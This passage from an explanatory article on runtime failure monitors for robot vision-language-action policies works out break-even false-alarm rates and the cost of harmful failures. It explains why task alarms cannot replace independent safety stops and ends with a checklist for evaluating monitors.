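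| C | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |

A failed run needs a reset whether or not the monitor stops it, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining steps:

saving = c(T_f − t_d)

A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt, but the robot doesn't have to finish the run it abandoned:

loss = 1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)

Per attempt, the monitor makes a correct alarm with probability p·d and a false one with probability (1 − p)·f, where f is the share of successful runs it stops. It breaks even when p·d × saving = (1 − p)·f × loss. Solving for f gives

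f* = p/(1 − p) × d·c(T_f − t_d) / (1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa))

For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves 0.09 resets and a false one adds 1.24, so one false alarm cancels out about 14 correct ones. In 1,000 runs, the monitor stops about 121 of 137 failures, saving 10.8 resets in total. To break even, it can raise false alarms in at most 1.01% of the 863 successful runs, which is fewer than nine. The actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which added 78 resets. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

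A detector that flagged every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps of each failed run. Even then, acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. The exact limit depends on the policy and on when the false alarms occur.

The result depends on the assumption that a reset is a loss equal to ten successful runs. If the loss equals only two, the break-even rate for the OpenVLA-OFT monitor rises to about 4%, which is still below the actual 7.25%.

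### No tested monitor beat never intervening

The main comparison, with the two VLAs at full strength, did not show that any monitor lowered costs compared with letting every run continue. Sending the robot into the recovery routine instead of resetting it cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not reliably bring it below zero. Across a wider set of 15 comparisons, the monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but never passed on the cost calculation.

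One reason is that every failure in the data ran to the 220-step limit, so a step counter could separate failures from successes perfectly without detecting anything about the robot. Another reason is that alarm thresholds did not transfer well to new runs. A monitor modelled on *SAFE* was tuned to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs but raised them in 26.5% of new successful runs.

Monitors help more when failures are common, because there are more runs to rescue. On weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the *SAFE*-style monitor lowered costs in three of six evaluations, with the largest gain where 34% of runs failed. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar pattern for software agents, where interventions did the most harm to agents that usually succeeded. In one set of paired runs, interventions rescued 7 tasks and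 spoiled 11.

*OGAM*'s results compare well with these. It stopped 87 to 100% of failures across four VLAs, with false stops in only 3 to 5% of successful runs. If its runs had the same relative lengths and prices as in *RESCUE*, the break-even false-stop rate would be about 4% for OpenVLA, which failed in half of the paraphrased runs, and 1.3% for π0.5, which rarely failed. The actual rates were 4.8% and 4.2%. OpenVLA's rate is based on three false stops in 63 runs, too few to tell whether it is really above break-even. For π0.5, stopping would probably cost more than it saved.

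### When a failure can hurt someone

*RESCUE* puts a price on time lost in a simulation. The prices are assumed rather than measured in a workplace, and none of the failures broke anything or injured anyone. The conclusion therefore applies to a robot whose worst mistake is to waste a few minutes.

If failures can do harm, a correct alarm is worth much more. Let K be the average harm per failed run, measured in resets, and suppose that half of the detected failures are stopped before the harm occurs. The saving from a correct alarm then grows by K/2. The loss from a false alarm grows too, by 0.159K, because the new attempt may also go wrong. With the other OpenVLA-OFT values unchanged, this gives:

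| Average harm per failed run | Tolerable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 5.9% |
| 10 resets | 25% |
| 100 resets | 41% |

At the monitor's actual rate of 7.25%, acting on its alarms becomes worthwhile when the average failed run does as much harm as about 1.3 resets. If an accident is as bad as 10,000 resets, one accident in 7,500 failed runs is enough to reach that average. But the tolerable rate never exceeds 44%, because the monitor prevents only 44% of the harm and every reset starts another risky attempt.

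This calculation favours sensitive alarms only if they come early enough and the stop itself is safe.

### Why a task alarm cannot replace a safety monitor

A robot can put a plate on the right stack but hit somebody's arm on the way. If the run is recorded only as a success, the monitor treats it as normal, just as the drone's learned limits could include a risky landing. Conversely, a robot that freezes in front of the stack has failed its task but may not be harming anyone.

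The alarms are also too slow and too uncertain for this role. Catching 19% of failures by the halfway point may help in deciding when to retry, but a person walking towards the robot needs protection within a fraction of a second every time. A monitor that reads the VLA's internal numbers is also not independent of the VLA.

A learned monitor can check for danger directly if its designers define a safe set instead of task success. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes such a monitor for a VLA-driven arm. Without it, the arm left the safe set in 83 of 180 runs with deliberate faults. When the monitor raises an alarm, it sets the motion command to zero and the joint brakes lock the arm. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. But the boundary of the safe set is learned, so this monitor needs the same proof of validity as any other learned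 barrier function.

A sensible design lets the task alarm request a retry, a slower speed or human help, and leaves the emergency stop to an independent monitor with its own sensors and fixed limits. The task alarm should never be able to release that stop.

### A checklist for judging a monitor

1. **Missed hazards.** Count dangerous situations separately from failed tasks, and create them by fault injection if they are rare. Report how many the test contained. *OGAM* caught all 11 of π0.5's failures, but a monitor that misses nearly one failure in four would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score in such a small test.
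2. **False alarms per operating hour.** A percentage per run hides how often people have to deal with them. A robot that repeats a 30-second task makes 120 attempts an hour, so a 5% rate means about six false alarms an hour. Measure the rate in the workplace, because it can be several times the rate the designer aimed for.
3. **Warning time against time needed.** Compare the shortest warnings, not the average, with the longest time the intervention takes. The airport robot needs 1.7 seconds to react and stop from full speed. Any time spent confirming the alarm, such as Uber's one-second delay, comes on top.
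4. **Outcome after intervention.** Run the robot from the same starting conditions with and without the monitor, and count the runs it rescued, the runs it spoiled and any harm in either group. Include a simple timer in the comparison. In *RESCUE*, a rule that stopped every unfinished OpenVLA-OFT run at step 168 cost far less than the monitor that checked for movement.
5. **Human restarts.** Count the stops that the robot cannot clear by itself and how long each one takes. If a person needs two minutes per restart, six false alarms an hour take up 12 minutes of that person's time for every robot.
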